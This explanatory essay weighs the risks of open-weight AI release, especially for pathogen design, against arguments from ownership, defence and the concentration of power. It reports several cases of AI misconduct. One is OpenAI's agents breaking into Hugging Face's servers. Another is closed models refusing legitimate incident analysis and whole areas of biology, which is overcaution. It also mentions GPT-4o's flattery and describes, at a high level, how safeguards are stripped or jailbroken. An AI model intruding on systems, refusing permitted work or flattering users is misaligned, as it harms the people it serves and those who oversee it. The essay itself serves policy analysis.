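# Open AI Models and Dangerous Capabilities: Where to Draw the Line

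## What open release means and why pathogen design is the hard case

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine what it can do. A closed model stays on servers controlled by its developer or a licensed host, and people use it remotely. Anthropic's Claude is closed, DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama models are open-weight, and OpenAI and Google release both kinds. Developers, governments and researchers disagree over whether some abilities, above all the ability to help make or design pathogens, are too dangerous to release openly.

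In July 2026 that disagreement reached the White House. The Chinese company Moonshot AI put its language model Kimi K3 online on July 16 and, as Graham and Xu relate in *Kimi’s Tightrope*, published the weights later that month. Moonshot said K3 trailed the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI but beat some leading closed models on some tests, CBS News reported in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. American officials returned to restrictions that their colleagues had blocked the year before, including placing Chinese labs on a trade blacklist, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump under pressure from all sides over*, and White House officials accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's best model by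 training on its outputs. More than 270 companies and organisations signed a letter opposing any ban, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft published. Anthropic did not sign, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied ever seeking a ban. The White House then drew up a voluntary framework that does not restrict open models after release, as Axios reported in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

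Most of that dispute was about trade and competition. The narrower question about pathogens depends on what a developer gives up by publishing weights but would keep under other forms of access.

### Degrees of access

Open and closed are the ends of a range. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, describes a series of steps from private models to models released with their code and data. Managed access, in which a developer gives a tool only to vetted users under conditions, belongs on the same scale.

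| Degree of access | What a user can do | What the developer can see | What the developer can stop or withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing, unless the user works for the developer | All use | Everything |
| Hosted chat | Type requests into an app or website | Requests, answers and account details | Single answers, whole accounts, or the model itself |
| API (a programming interface) | Build the model into other software and, with some models, train it further on the host's servers | Requests and answers, but not always what the customer's product does with them | The same, and further training as well |
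| Managed access | Use a restricted tool or dataset after vetting | Who the users are and, if the tool stays on the developer's servers, what they do | A user's access, though not copies already handed over |
| Open weights | Run the model privately, change it, pass it on | Download counts and little else | Future versions only |
| Full open source | The same, and study or repeat the training with the code and data | Download counts and little else | Future versions only |

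The sharpest change comes when a developer publishes the weights. Until then, every request passes through a machine that the developer or its host controls. CBS News reported that when Anthropic found that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, it banned and reported the accounts and used the findings to strengthen its safeguards. If the same people had run an open-weight model on their own hardware, its developer would not have known.

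Managed access restricts who can use a tool or dataset rather than which requests are allowed. Steph Guerra, a molecular biologist who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the research organisation RAND, cites human genome data as a precedent. Researchers can get it under conditions that protect the people it came from, but the public cannot. Google DeepMind similarly limits AlphaProteo, a protein-design model, to selected researchers. Guerra describes the goal as defining precisely who counts as a legitimate user, then giving those people the most powerful tools and data they need.

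"Open source" is often used loosely to mean open weights. Meta's Llama models, for instance, come without training code and under a restrictive licence. K3 also has conditions. A company with more than $20 million in yearly revenue must reach an agreement with Moonshot before it sells access to the model as a cloud service. Courts can enforce this term against businesses they can find, but it does little to stop a person who already has a copy and is planning a crime. Anyone can download K3, but not everyone can run it, because it takes up 1.56 terabytes and needs considerable computing power. If a user rents it from a cloud company instead, that company can monitor the use, as Moonshot can when it hosts the model itself.

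### Permanent weights, removable safeguards

In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, and outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that people download more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a popular model-sharing site. OpenAI cannot withdraw gpt-oss in the same way. Hugging Face could delete its copy, which Bengio and colleagues think would hinder many casual misusers, but anyone who had saved the file could keep using it or repost it elsewhere. OpenAI could also publish a corrected version, but it could not make people switch.

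Both sides in the July dispute accept this but disagree about what follows from it. The letter that Microsoft published concedes that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. Amodei likewise says that released weights cannot be withdrawn.

One thing that plainly follows is that testing before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one, because the developer gets no second chance. Practice lags well behind. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of the evaluation practices that they recommend, and most met none. (The practices are the reviewers' own proposal, so the developers broke no rule.)

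Users can remove the safeguards from an open model. Some safeguards are filters, separate programs that check requests and answers, which people who run the model on their own computers can leave out. Others, such as refusal training, are built into the weights, and a person who can change the weights can undo them. Guerra's team at RAND tested several open-weight models, judged their abilities comparable to those of frontier models, and found it "pretty trivial and low-cost" to remove their safeguards. Casper and colleagues make the more general claim that enough effort will undo any model's safeguards, so protection against tampering can at best make removing them onerous.

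Closed models can also be misused. People trick them into giving forbidden answers, which is known as jailbreaking, and Guerra stresses that any single safeguard can be evaded. Thieves could also steal closed weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025. But unlike the developer of an open model, the developer of a closed model may notice a jailbreak and can then fix the flaw for all users at once.

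With biology, a person may not need to remove any safeguards. The biosecurity group SecureBio put dangerous questions to 52 models from ten developers. Its *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that the most cautious model refused almost all of them, while the most cautious open-weight model, as released, refused fewer than half.

### Uncensored models

An uncensored model is an open-weight model that someone has altered or trained so that it does not refuse requests. Taking away refusals adds no knowledge. It exposes whatever the original training left in the weights, so an uncensored version of a weak model is still weak, and the danger of an uncensored version depends on what the underlying model can do. (Someone can also train a model further to give it new harmful abilities, which is a different operation and usually a more demanding one.)

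Such models are easy to find. According to CBS News, a search on Hugging Face for "abliterated", a slang term for a model stripped of its refusals, brings up more than 8,000 entries. Peter Garraghan, who founded the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an abliterated version. These figures measure the supply of such models, not how many people use them or for what.

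Many of the reasons for wanting a model that refuses less are ordinary. *BioTIER* (2026), the paper behind SecureBio's test, describes developers who refuse whole categories of biology to be on the safe side, which also blocks legitimate science. A novelist plotting a poisoning or a nurse with a question about overdoses can be refused too. In one well-documented case, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face staff tried to investigate with advanced closed models, including Claude Opus, but the models' guardrails misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it. The staff used open-weight models instead. Some people simply dislike having a machine decline a lawful request.

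Other uses are vile. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Technically, the people who make it rely on the same freedom that the novelist and the security team want.

### What sets biology apart

Biology is dual-use throughout, since the same knowledge serves vaccines and weapons. A researcher who understands how a virus evades the immune system can design a better vaccine, and someone with other aims could look for a worse virus. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of biological AI, observes that the same capabilities make the models useful to both researchers and attackers. A developer therefore cannot make a model safe by removing a subject without also removing a good deal of medicine. The two uses often differ in the purpose of the person asking. The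 developer of a closed model can sometimes infer that purpose from an account's history or check it by vetting, but the developer of an open-weight model can do neither.

Biology differs from other dual-use fields, such as chemistry and computer security, because some pathogens spread by themselves. An attacker using bombs needs more of them to do more harm, but a contagious pathogen multiplies in the people it infects, so the eventual harm may be unrelated to the attacker's numbers or budget. Most pathogens could not cause a pandemic, so the worry is about the few that might.

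Defence is slow by comparison. An August 2025 RAND report by Casey Aveggio and colleagues concluded that biology currently favours the attacker, according to the blog post *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*. AI could shift that balance in either direction, because the systems that could help attackers may also speed up outbreak detection and vaccine development. Supporters and opponents of open release disagree about how much they will do so.

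Direct evidence is also unusually hard to get. A researcher who tested whether a model helps people make a real weapon could breach national law or the Biological Weapons Convention, and publishing the result might help an attacker. Researchers therefore mostly measure performance on harmless stand-in tasks, such as culturing low-risk bacteria, and governments often classify other findings. Anyone setting limits on open release in biology has less evidence to work with than the stakes seem to warrant.

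### Three kinds of help and the stages of an attack

Claims that a model "helps with bioweapons" run together three different kinds of help.

A model may find and explain facts that are already available in textbooks, papers and websites. The benefit is that readers get the material faster and fitted to their question and level. The reply "it is all on the internet anyway" applies best to this kind of help.

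Laboratory work often fails, and troubleshooting it depends largely on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people usually acquire only by working at the bench. Less of this knowledge is written down. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. That was a benchmark result, and someone would still have to carry out the model's advice in the laboratory.

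The third kind is design, which means proposing new sequences for proteins or whole genomes. The main tools are biological design models, trained on protein or genetic sequences. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) likewise separates them from language models that give technical guidance. Researchers have already used a design model to generate a significantly modified virus that infects bacteria, not people. Many designs fail when built, so these models mainly help people who can make and test several. The usual defence of open release, that the information is already on the internet, is weakest for design because a new sequence did not exist until the model produced it. Most biological AI tools are already open-weight.

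The boundary between these kinds is weakening. AI agents can now operate specialised design software, and developers are adding chat interfaces that let people without training use it. Bengio and colleagues found little research on how much these changes widen access in practice.

Whatever the help, a person who means harm still has several stages to get through:

- planning, which includes deciding on an aim and learning what it would take;
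- materials, meaning equipment, supplies and something biological to start from;
- making the agent;
- testing whether it does what its maker intended;
- release, including getting the agent into a form that someone can spread.

Guerra calls getting information out of a model "one small step" on this path, with technical, operational and motivational barriers all along it. Explanation helps mostly with planning, troubleshooting with making and testing, and design with choosing what to make. None of the three provides materials, which is why people often propose checks on custom DNA orders as an alternative to controls on models.

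Help at one stage raises the danger only to the extent that the stage was holding someone back. A novice may understand the plan but fail at bench work that a trained virologist finds routine. The virologist may have no wish to do harm, or nowhere to do it unobserved. Guerra expects that model safeguards would not slow a sophisticated state weapons programme at all, since it has its own staff, money and laboratories. Most tests examine a single tool at a single stage, and Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear whether the results overstate or understate the risk of the whole sequence.

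## The case that a model is the user's own tool, like a car or a knife

Eric Hartford, who makes and publishes uncensored models, gave several reasons for doing so in a 2023 blog post, *Uncensored Models*. The plainest is about property: "It's my computer, it should do what I want." He wrote that his toaster toasts when he wants, his car drives where he wants and his knife cuts what he wants, so he saw no reason why a model on his own machine should decide whether to answer him.

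He also objected to the values behind the refusals. The models he modified had learned to refuse from ChatGPT's answers, and he thought they had also picked up American popular culture and a liberal bias. He wanted Republicans, Democrats, Christians and Muslims each to have their own model, built from one without refusals. He called it "unarguably a good thing" for a public web service to resist dangerous questions, but he objected to refusals in models people run at home. He closed by telling readers that they were responsible for what they did with a model's output, as they would be with a knife, a car or a lighter.

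In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Jeremy Howard (2023) used a similar intuition to argue against licensing. Howard, who co-founded the machine learning teaching group fast.ai, was responding to a proposal for government standards, and possibly licences, for the most advanced models. He argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose device such as a pen or a computer will never do harm, so the only way to be sure that people cannot misuse a general-purpose model is to let nobody handle it directly. For tools such as pens, the law instead punishes the wrongdoer and leaves the maker alone, unless the maker was negligent or clearly contributed to the harm.

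Andrew Ng, a Coursera co-founder who teaches at Stanford, compares AI models to electric motors. In TIME he pointed out that a motor's maker cannot know whether it will go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, he used the comparison to argue against rules that treat larger models as riskier. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either could run machinery in a weapons laboratory. He would regulate medical devices, biological products and weapons, but not motors.

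Ng also opposed California's SB 1047. In his newsletter piece *Blenders Versus Bombs*, he warned that the bill could make developers liable if someone used their models to cause, for example, $500 million in damage. He wrote that motor makers under such a law would shut down or make motors too small to be useful. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, as the law review article *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) recounts.

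Since then the ownership view has entered state law through Montana's Right to Compute Act, passed in 2025. Montana Code Annotated's *Legislative findings* (2025) derives a right to own and use "technological tools" from the state constitution's protections of property and free expression. Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025) lets the government restrict private computing for lawful purposes only where the limit is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest." Legislators in Ohio, South Dakota and New Hampshire took up similar measures, according to Gizmodo's *Right to Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US*, which also noted that such laws are convenient for companies building data centres. New Hampshire's version, listed in LegiScan's *Relating to the right to compute* (2025), was a proposed constitutional amendment stating that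 the right "shall not be infringed", but the state's House voted it down in January 2026.

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Adults may own general-purpose tools and use them in private for any lawful end.
2. If someone commits a crime with such a tool, the guilt belongs to that person and not to the maker or the other owners.
3. Asking, reading and computing do not harm anyone in themselves.
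4. A model on one's own computer is a general-purpose tool.
5. So neither its maker nor the government should decide what its owner may ask.

Most people already accept that knives and pens are the user's own tools. It is harder to decide whether a model that could help someone make a pathogen belongs in the same class.

Even if the argument holds, it protects only what people do with a model they already have. It does not require a developer to release weights, just as a right to own knives does not require a cutler to sell any particular blade. It also allows a developer to train a model that never learned virology, since Hartford objected to models that could answer but refused to. The argument therefore counts most against governments that would forbid release and against makers who build in refusals. Montana's law also leaves room for some limits, since preventing mass killing is about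 as compelling an interest as a government can have, but a court would still have to decide whether a given limit was necessary and narrow enough.

### Asking and computing

Hartford wrote that wondering how bombs are made is nothing like making one and setting it off, and that neither the knowledge nor the curiosity is illegal. Howard made a similar argument from the mathematics. He reasoned that a model only turns numbers into other numbers and has no effect on anything until somebody uses it, so developing one cannot be a harmful activity.

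The argument from curiosity has merit, but it defends the person asking better than it defends releasing the weights. People in free countries may read about poisons without explaining why, and anyone who could see what they ask their own computers would learn much about their health, politics and faith. Whoever publishes the weights, however, makes answers available to everyone who later gets a copy, without knowing who will ask or why. Courts have sometimes treated publishing dangerous instructions differently from reading them.

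Howard's point about calculation is weaker now than it was in 2023, when a person usually stood between a model's output and any action. Developers now run models as agents that operate other software, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face. Howard foresaw automated systems and proposed disclosure and safety checks for anyone who connects AI to sensitive infrastructure. Inspectors could enforce these requirements in a hospital or a commercial laboratory, but it would be much harder to enforce them against an owner who makes the connection at home and tells nobody.

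### Where a model differs from a knife

| Feature | Kitchen knife | Car | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst harm from one misuse | A few deaths | Dozens of deaths | Disputed; millions, if it helped someone start a pandemic |
| Skill needed for the worst misuse | Almost none | Ability to drive | Great, though the model may supply part of it |
| Cost of another copy | A new knife | A new car | Almost nothing |
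| Traceability | Poor | Number plate and registration | Poor once someone has downloaded it |
| Recall | Possible through shops | Possible through owner records | Impossible in practice |
| Benefit to ordinary owners | Large | Large | Large and still growing |

The comparison to a car or a knife is strongest when it concerns the benefits to users. In *Here's how anyone can easily use private, open weight models*, Micah Lee (2026) described using an uncensored version of a DeepSeek model to research tools related to a leaked dataset on about 41,000 employees of the US Department of Homeland Security. Lee does not trust OpenAI or Anthropic with his data, and someone examining a government leak has good reason to care who can read his questions. He used the model through a hosted chatbot, however, so the example only loosely fits the idea of a tool on one's own computer. The Journal of Democracy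 essay *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026) defends open models as tools for activists against authoritarian governments. Such people would lose a lot under a rule that took open models away from everybody.

The comparison begins to fail because models can be copied. A shop that sells a knife to a murderer arms one person, but model weights, as Howard stressed, are just numbers, and anyone who has them can share them with friends for free. He took this as a reason to give up on control and to treat sharing as a good, as programmers do with other software. Copying also means that one owner's changes can spread to all the others, which doesn't happen with knives. If someone strips the refusals from a model and posts the result, others can use it without repeating the work.

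The motor comparison has a different weakness, because a model can also advise its user. A motor can turn machinery in a weapons laboratory, as Ng says, but it cannot explain why an experiment failed. People generally expect more restraint from an expert adviser than from a tool such as a drill. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that a model is "like a helper", and that people can take an open one home and use it as they please.

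The motor comparison fits specialised models even less well. The proposal that Howard attacked excluded narrow models, such as one built to make pathogens more virulent, as better suited to targeted rules. Ng's own principle also supports targeted rules for these models, because a model built for a single dangerous purpose is already an application.

The defenders have a better case on skill. Ng observes that ChatGPT will give sensible advice on winning an Olympic medal, such as finding a good coach and training hard, but winning one remains very difficult. He says advice on a bioweapon would likewise leave the laboratory work just as hard. Most of the biologists he consulted agreed that the work would be hard even with AI. The analogy is fair for a beginner but less reassuring about someone who already has most of the skill, since a good coach can make the difference for an athlete who is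 nearly good enough. Measurements are needed to show how much models help either person.

The largest difference between a model and a car or knife is the worst harm that one misuse could cause. In Nice in 2016, a man drove a lorry into a crowd and killed 86 people, which is close to the most anyone has killed with one vehicle. A contagious pathogen could keep killing after the attacker had stopped. But this difference exists only if the model brings an attacker closer to such a pathogen. If it can't, Hartford's comparison to a knife is reasonable.

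### Licences, crash standards and a "DMV for AI"

Hartford's car drives where he wants, but on public roads he needs a licence and a registered vehicle, and its maker had to build it to crash standards. *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, a defence of uncensored models that he published on his blog and that was apparently written by OpenAI's GPT-4, makes a similar point. It says that society lets people drive despite the potential for misuse and sets rules for them. This is a sound reply to anyone who wants a total ban, but it also supports having some rules.

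In August 2026 the other side used the car comparison too, when David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, called a proposed oversight body a "DMV for AI". The DMV, or Department of Motor Vehicles, is the state office that issues driving licences in America, and it is notorious for its queues. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed the body, modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers, and that the heads of several AI companies praised the idea. *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) quotes Sacks predicting that models would line up for government tests and that this would slow American companies "horribly" while China won. He also likened the plan to the agencies that approve medicines and aircraft, which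 he said take years.

Jeremy Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* (2026) that most people support licensing drivers and inspecting cars. He added that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, and that regulation is not the main reason the car industry has a few large firms. These examples show that safety rules need not ruin an industry or hand it to the biggest companies. They do not show that a testing body for AI would be quick, and Sacks could be right that there would be a queue.

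The jibe also gets car regulation slightly wrong. A DMV licenses drivers and registers vehicles, but it does not approve new designs. In the United States, carmakers certify that their new cars meet federal safety standards, and the national regulator can test cars afterwards and order a recall. This system is much lighter than the approval process Sacks described, and it works because the maker can trace the cars. It suits closed models well enough, but an open model would need to be checked before release, which is roughly what Dario Amodei of Anthropic asks for. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that he wants mandatory safety tests for both open and closed models.

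Managed access resembles a driving licence, but model weights can be copied for free. A vetted user who receives them can give a copy to someone who failed the vetting.

Sacks would rely on the courts. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that he wants product liability, rather than an approval regime, to discipline AI companies. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) also reports that he holds developers responsible for safety, though he called the wider fears "a panic". He disagrees with Hartford, who holds the user responsible, and with Ng, who thinks a maker cannot answer for what strangers do later.

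Liability applies only after the harm, whoever carries it. The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume that someone can pay for the damage afterwards, and that nobody can pay for a catastrophe. Criminal punishment has a similar limit, because it deters only people who expect to be caught and who care about being caught. Liability and punishment work tolerably for stabbings and car crashes, but in an engineered epidemic they would come too late to help the victims.

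### Explosives and what goes into them

Quarries and demolition firms need explosives, but governments require licences to buy and keep them because one misuse can kill many people. The requirement applies even though most owners would do no harm and dynamite does nothing until somebody sets it off, which is what Howard says of models.

Ng could class explosives as weapons and keep his rule about motors, because *Blenders Versus Bombs* accepts that lawmakers may ban whole classes of application, "like certain types of munitions". Precursors, the ordinary chemicals from which people can make explosives, are harder to fit into his rule, because lawmakers sometimes regulate the technology itself. Fertiliser is as general-purpose as a motor, and its uses are overwhelmingly good. Yet governments began to control some kinds of it after bombers used it, most notoriously in Oklahoma City in 1995,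 where 168 people died. The European Union bars shops from selling certain precursors to the general public above set concentrations and makes sellers report suspicious purchases.

They leave most owners alone. Shops can still sell weak solutions, and farmers can still buy fertiliser. The AI equivalent would be a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which stricter rules begin, with every model below it free of them. Monitoring sales would not work for models, though. A bomber uses up his materials and may need to buy enough of them to attract notice, but a model download is the same size whoever makes it and never runs out.

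The ownership side can reasonably reply that precursor rules restrict chemicals but not chemistry textbooks, and that a model is more like a textbook. On this view, governments should guard the physical steps, as Howard suggested in 2023. He conceded that if benchtop DNA printers, which make DNA to order, could produce a dangerous pathogen, securing them all would be "a big job", but said it would be a smaller and less invasive one than restricting the world's computers. Whether such checks could replace limits on models depends on how well they work.

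### A worked example

A rough formula brings these comparisons together:

expected deaths = owners × share who misuse the tool × chance that a misuse succeeds × deaths from each success

The figures below are invented. They show how the formula behaves and estimate nothing.

| Case | Owners | Share who misuse it | Chance of success | Deaths per success | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
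| Knives | 100 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |
| A model, if misuse always succeeds | 1 million | 1 in a million | 1 | 1 million | 1 million |
| The same model, if misuse seldom succeeds | 1 million | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 1,000 |

Howard wrote that most people "are not Bad Guys", and in the example that is true of nearly all the model's owners. Only one in a million is malicious, a far smaller share than among knife owners. Yet if that one person is certain to succeed, the model's expected death toll is 100 times that of the knives. If his chance is 1 in 100, the two tolls are equal, and if it is 1 in 1,000, the model's toll is a tenth of the knives'. Cutting the deaths per success from a million to 1,000, with success certain, would also reduce the model's expected toll to that level, 1,000 deaths.

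The dispute is therefore about the last two factors, the chance of success and the number of deaths. For knives both are about 1, so people can judge the tool by how many owners are violent, and the ownership argument seems complete. For a model, both sides can agree that nearly every owner is decent and still reach results a thousandfold apart. Ng in effect puts the chance of success very low. Those who worry most about pathogens think a model could raise it, and they put the number of deaths very high.

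An average also doesn't show how the risk is distributed. In the last row of the table, 1,000 expected deaths means a 999 in 1,000 chance that nobody dies and a 1 in 1,000 chance that a million people do. Someone who especially wants to avoid the worst outcome may reject that risk while tolerating 10,000 separate stabbings. The formula also leaves out each tool's benefits and includes deaths an attacker could have caused without the model.

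Ng himself recommends this sort of arithmetic. His Senate statement advises listing the steps to a catastrophe, estimating the probability of each and multiplying. He tried it on the chance of an AI system wiping out humanity within a century, using probabilities of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 100, and got 1 in 10 million. He called the calculation hypothetical and the assumptions debatable. The method is useful because it makes people say which step they think is hard. But the errors multiply too, so three guesses that are each ten times too low give an answer a thousand times too low. A single list of steps also covers only one route to disaster, and the chances of other routes have to be added.

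Ng gave no figures for bioweapons and asked for a proper study of the steps. He expects that well-funded drug companies would be using AI to produce many new cures quickly and cheaply before a poorly funded terrorist could use it to create dangerous organisms, and he suggested treating those cures as an early warning. The warning could come late, because drug companies, unlike attackers, must spend years proving in trials that their products are safe.

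## The case that open release makes society safer

Someone who rejects every claim about ownership could still favour open release because they think society is safer when many people hold powerful models than when a few companies do. This is a claim about consequences, so evidence can count against it. Its best-known statement is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter Microsoft published on July 24, 2026.

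The signers begin with open-source software, whose code programmers share and which now supports most of the internet. They expect open weights to do the same for AI. A start-up or a university can build on a strong model without paying to train one. Competition among developers, cloud companies and chip makers lowers prices. Customers keep control of their data, and no single supplier can lock them in. Amodei, replying for Anthropic three days later, agreed with nearly all of this. But a factory or a school would lose little if its open model lacked knowledge of virology, so these benefits are not enough to decide whether a model with that knowledge should be published.

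The signers concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but oppose prohibition for three safety reasons: defenders need models about as capable as those attackers use, relying on a few closed providers creates single points of failure, and outsiders who can examine a model will find its flaws. The signers never mention biology, and the only attackers they discuss are cyberattackers.

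### Who signed, and what they stand to gain

According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), Microsoft coordinated the letter. The first 25 signers included Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Palantir and Hugging Face, and none of them sold access to a closed frontier model, as Tom's Hardware pointed out in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Google and OpenAI, which do sell such access, joined over the following weekend. That left Anthropic as the only frontier lab to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*.

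How a company makes money helps predict its position on open models, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observed. Nvidia gains from every new model that creates demand for its chips, and Hugging Face built its business on open models. CNA reported that the heads of Microsoft and Palantir have argued that open models help control costs because customers can run them in their own data centres. Anthropic and OpenAI earn their revenue from closed models and are preparing to sell shares to the public. Cheap open rivals could reduce their profit margins, though Axios added that restrictions could also hurt both companies by making AI more expensive and slowing its adoption. Amodei says that protecting American AI companies from competition "has never been my goal".

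OpenAI has much the same commercial interest as Anthropic and signed anyway, so commercial interest alone does not explain who signed. But signing required little of OpenAI and committed nobody to publish any weights. Artzi (2026) complained in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that self-interest on all sides was keeping the discussion shallow. These interests are a good reason to check both sides' claims, though they don't show which claims are false.

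### Defenders and the Hugging Face attack

The supporters' main example is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents from July 9 to July 13, 2026. Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents they were. Its staff had a log of more than 17,000 events to work through, and they wanted AI to read most of it.

Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with closed models, but these blocked their requests because the requests contained the attacker's real commands, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) later reported that Anthropic's Opus and Fable "refused a large part of that work". The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. They finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days,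 and they did not have to send the attacker's data or the credentials in the logs to another company.

Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues from this that guardrails mostly obstruct defenders. Attackers already use AI agents and respect no guardrails, he says, while defenders follow the rules and make requests that look much like an attacker's. "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," he said (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Nvidia wants regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities" (*Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*). Sacks went further and saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models do not refuse.

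The incident doesn't support as much as Sacks took from it. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. The attack also didn't come from an open model. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its agents ran on a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype. It had been testing these models with their refusals reduced.

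OpenAI then admitted Hugging Face to a managed access programme, which lets vetted defenders use its models for security work. With that access on July 9, Hugging Face might not have needed GLM-5.2, but it would still have had to send sensitive logs to another company. Managed access also helps only defenders who applied in advance. Many hospitals, schools and small firms will not have done so, and attackers target them too.

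The example carries over to biology only in part. In computer security, attackers and defenders look for the same software flaws, and when a defender finds one first, the software's maker can send a fix to millions of machines within days. A biologist who learns how a virus could become more dangerous has no such fix to send, because someone still has to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine, which Amodei expects to take years even in the best case. Far fewer organisations develop vaccines or watch for outbreaks than have servers to protect, so a vetting scheme could probably reach most of the defenders in biology.

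Supporters of open release can answer that vetting tends to favour large institutions in rich countries. A university laboratory in a poorer country might wait longest for help with a local outbreak. A vaccine researcher whose closed model refuses to discuss a virus is in much the same position as Hugging Face's staff were. This is a fair point, but GLM-5.2 was good enough for Hugging Face even though more capable closed models existed. Defenders may need a good open model, but not every ability of the best one.

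### A few closed providers

If hospitals, banks and ministries all depend on a handful of closed models, one fault or one company's decision can affect them all at once. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite a precedent from the 2000s, when worms spread through Microsoft Windows because so many computers ran it. Attackers who find a weakness in a popular AI model can likewise exploit it in every product that relies on the model. If thieves took the weights of a closed model, they would also have a tool that most defenders lack.

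Customers who rely on closed models also risk losing access to them. In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports that someone had jailbroken Fable, according to Forlini. Both models were offline for nearly three weeks, Axios reported, and anyone who relied on them had to wait or switch. No government could have done that to copies of an open model on private machines, so customers would have benefited from the fact that open weights can't be withdrawn, which is what worries critics of open release.

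The argument is also political, because whoever runs a closed model decides what its users may ask and can change the terms or cut them off. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Sacks called the leading closed labs "already a duopoly" in revenue and accused them of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about who can check the companies' work. They write that if only a few firms have the expertise to build the best models, only those firms' researchers have the deep access that safety research needs.

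Kapoor and Narayanan also worry about governments. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they ask supporters of restrictions where they would stop. Would they ban open weights, require approval for every new model, or limit where researchers may go? Unless supporters can answer, the two expect demands for restrictions to grow as models improve.

Open release spreads access to models more than the ability to make them. Training a leading model is still so expensive that few organisations can do it, and everyone else depends on those few to keep publishing. Use is also concentrated. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites Hugging Face data in which about 200 models, or 0.01% of the total, account for nearly half of all downloads. A flaw in one of those models can pass into everything people build from it, so open models could expose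 many users to the same flaw at once, as Windows has.

Concern about concentrated power is also a poor reason to release models with dangerous biological knowledge. An open model that was excellent at programming, law and languages but lacked virology knowledge would weaken a duopoly almost as much as one that included it. The best reply is that someone has to decide which knowledge is too dangerous, and whoever decides gains some of the power that open release was supposed to disperse. This is a serious objection to a vague or expanding list of forbidden subjects, but a weaker one to a short, published list of abilities that outsiders can dispute.

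### Many eyes

The programmer Eric Raymond wrote in 1999 that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Anyone can read the code of open-source software, so someone is likely to notice an error. That person or another writes a correction, and users install it. This doesn't always work, and in 2014 researchers found Heartbleed, a serious flaw that had been for about two years in public code that much of the web relied on. Still, the method has worked well enough that companies and armies now trust open-source software.

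The signers expect the same of open weights, but weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read line by line, and no single number corresponds to a mistake the way a faulty line of code does. Researchers instead test how a model behaves, measure what happens inside it as it answers, or train it further to see how its behavior changes. Having the weights makes much of this possible. People who use a closed model through its developer's servers usually see only its answers, and the developer can end their access.

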